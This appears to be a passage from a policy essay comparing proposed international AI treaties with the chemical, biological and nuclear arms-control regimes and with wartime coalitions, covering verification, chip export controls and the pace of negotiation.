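The AI industry would be harder to win over than the chemical industry. Pesticide companies lose almost nothing under a ban on nerve gas because they don't want to sell it, whereas an AI treaty might forbid a leading company's next product. A ban on intended misuse would also fail to cover a well-meaning developer who loses control of a model, so it cannot replace a limit on the technology.

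Threats and inspections can work together, as they did in Syria. After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes. Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks, and in less than a year it had handed over or destroyed nearly all of the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared. MAIM's proponents hope for a similar sequence, in which fear of attack makes a government accept inspectors. But Syria was a weak state in a civil war, and its most powerful ally wanted the deal.

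Syria had also kept some of its chemical weapons. UN and OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian government used sarin again in April 2017. Russia then used its Security Council veto to end their investigation. In 2018 the convention's members got around the veto by voting to let the OPCW itself name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, which was a mild penalty for chemical attacks on civilians.

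Hiding a small share of the total would matter more with AI. If a country had a million H100s and declared 99% of them, the remaining 10,000 could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about nine and a half months.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention was quicker to write because it left out inspections, the hardest part. Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, and President Nixon renounced the American programme the next year. The United States and the Soviet Union then submitted identical drafts, and countries began signing in April 1972. The convention bans biological weapons completely. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto.

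The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its bioweapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug company. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths.

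Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet bioweapons program Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their old facilities in 1991. The Biological Weapons Convention had given him no way to check. Without inspections, a ban fails both to catch violators and to reassure officials who might see no need to cheat if they knew others were complying.

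Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began talks on adding inspections in 1995. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss real violations while exposing military and commercial secrets. Companies and armed forces would say the same about inspections of AI research, with some reason. A small laboratory can study dangerous microbes under cover of making vaccines, just as a small team can improve training methods under cover of ordinary software work. MIRI's proposed restrictions on research would therefore be roughly as hard to verify as the ban on biological weapons, while its limits on chips would be closer to the nuclear and chemical treaties. The case of Vladimir Pasechnik, who exposed the Soviet biological weapons program, supports MIRI's emphasis on whistleblowers, though he came forward some 15 years after the cheating began.

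### Supplier groups

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven exporting countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, France and Japan, began meeting in London the next year and had agreed on common rules for nuclear exports by 1977. These meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. The members adopt guidelines by consensus rather than by treaty, and each government applies them through its own export licences.

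The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the nearest match to controls on AI chips, though chips are in some ways easier to control. So few companies can make advanced AI chips that a smuggler has to divert finished ones. Many kinds of workshop can make centrifuge parts, which helped the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan use suppliers in several countries to sell enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

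The original members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group included both superpowers, which agreed that nobody else should get the bomb. American chip controls are aimed largely at China, which will soon be a major supplier itself. They look more like CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Such controls can slow a rival down, but they also give it a reason to build its own industry. A true equivalent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group would need to include China and aim its rules at third countries. MAIM's proposals for keeping chips from terrorists and rogue states come closest to this.

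Politics also weakens the rules. In 2008, under strong American pressure, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main export condition, although India had never joined the NPT. It did so because India was becoming more important as a partner and a market. Countries of similar importance would expect similar treatment under an AI regime.

### How AI differs

Existing institutions can survive some failures. Since the NPT took effect in 1970, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built their first bombs. That is four countries in 56 years, or one every 14 years, and the world has lived with the result. If one uncontrolled superintelligence could be fatal, an AI regime with the same record would not be good enough. If failures came at random at the rate of one every 14 years, the chance of getting through 20 years without any would be about 24%:

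e^(−20/14) ≈ 0.24

The comparison is rough, because three of the four countries were outside the NPT when they built their bombs and controls on advanced chips might work better than controls on nuclear material. But it shows why MIRI asks for stricter rules than any existing treaty contains, including explicit permission to use force. The NPT and the chemical and biological weapons conventions refer serious cases to the Security Council and contain no provision for bombing a violator. The penalties in the Baruch Plan, which never took effect, came closest to what MIRI proposes.

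The NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. MIRI's proposed halt would be fairer, since nobody could build superintelligence, but the countries leading in AI would have to give up much more. The United States and the Soviet Union could promote the NPT without giving up any warheads.

Another reason nuclear limits were easier to accept, Zaidi and Dafoe explain, is that additional warheads add little to a country's security once it can retaliate after any attack. They see no obvious point at which more powerful AI stops being useful. Two governments could therefore accept a limit of 1,550 warheads each, but might never feel that they had enough AI. The argument is weaker for governments that fear losing control of AI, because they would see a point beyond which more capability made them less safe.

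Governments paid for and controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private companies build AI and sell it throughout the economy. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, add that companies may weigh risks differently from governments and that AI changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. The time past treaties took to negotiate can be used to estimate how much that speed matters. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a limit that negotiators chose on their first day would have weakened by the following amounts by the time they finished.

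| A negotiation as long as the one for | Years | Fall in the computing needed |
|---|---|---|
| New START | 1 | 3 times |
| ABM Treaty | 2.5 | 16 times |
| NPT | 3 | 27 times |
| INF Treaty | 6 | About 700 times |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 12 | About 500,000 times |

The trend would probably not last 12 years, but even three years of it would make the original number useless. Negotiators can go faster when they are frightened and prepared. In 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British and Soviet officials finished a partial nuclear test ban in under two weeks, although they had been discussing a ban for years. They succeeded partly by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

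Fujimoto and Benz suspect it may be too early for AI arms control, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. They suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of limits. They are writing about military AI, where mistakes could accumulate slowly enough for these measures to work. Openness alone would do little about an intelligence recursion, though it could give negotiators the kind of preparation that made the test ban possible.

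Some conditions are more favorable for an agreement on AI today than they were for one on nuclear weapons in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that the great powers of 1946 knew less about each other than today's do, and that their economic systems put them in more direct conflict. But the world had already seen what an atomic bomb did to a city, and there might be no comparable warning about superintelligence before it was too late to negotiate.

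### Is a wartime coalition a better model?

MIRI's proposed treaty aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, so it would restrict superpowers and large companies as well as terrorists. MIRI therefore argues that the treaty should not be understood as nonproliferation, which keeps a dangerous technology from new owners but doesn't restrict those who already have it. MIRI also doubts that anyone could stop dangerous AI from spreading while the leading models kept improving.

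It therefore prefers the comparison with wartime alliances between rivals. Besides those against Germany and Japan, it cites Athens and Sparta against Persia, Venice and Spain against the Ottomans, and the campaign against Islamic State, in which the United States and Iran fought on the same side. Members of such coalitions accept enormous costs. At the peak of the Second World War, the United States spent more than 40% of its GDP on the war each year. Coalitions also plan for what comes afterwards. The Allies designed the postwar financial system at Bretton Woods while still fighting, and MIRI likewise intends its halt to be temporary.

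The comparison explains better than the NPT does why two rivals might give up something valuable at the same time. It also makes the expense of a halt look less extraordinary, since a world war would cost far more. MIRI concedes that critics could say the threat isn't external or can't be defeated, but answers that people can imagine a data centre full of artificial geniuses as a hostile foreign power.

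Comparing the coalition to the Greek cities' alliance against Persia overlooks the main difficulty, which is that the superintelligence the coalition fears would come from a laboratory in one of its own member states. A wartime ally that deserts usually makes its own defeat more likely, but a member that secretly kept building AI might expect to win everything unless it was sure it would lose control. Members would therefore have to watch one another much more closely than wartime allies do.

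The alliance against Germany is a warning that a common enemy may not stop allies from preparing to become rivals. During the war, the United States and Britain kept the atomic bomb secret from the Soviet Union, and Soviet spies stole the plans. Nine months after Japan surrendered, Baruch asked the same allies to trust one another with atomic energy, and they could not agree.

Success would also be harder to see. Allied governments could show their citizens a front line moving across a map, but a successful halt would produce no event to show. After ten quiet years, voters might reasonably ask whether the danger had ever been real. Arms control has more experience with this problem. Its routine inspections and regular data exchanges give each side something to lose by leaving, even when nobody feels afraid.

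MIRI accepts that its treaty would use many of the tools of nonproliferation, such as export controls and the monitoring of production. Comparing the treaty to a coalition against a common enemy therefore helps explain why leaders might sign it, but offers little guidance on how to make them comply afterwards. The comparison would fit much better after a serious accident in which an AI system acted against several countries at once, because the enemy would then be visible and separate from every government. However, a regime that could form only after such an accident would depend on the first one being small enough to survive.
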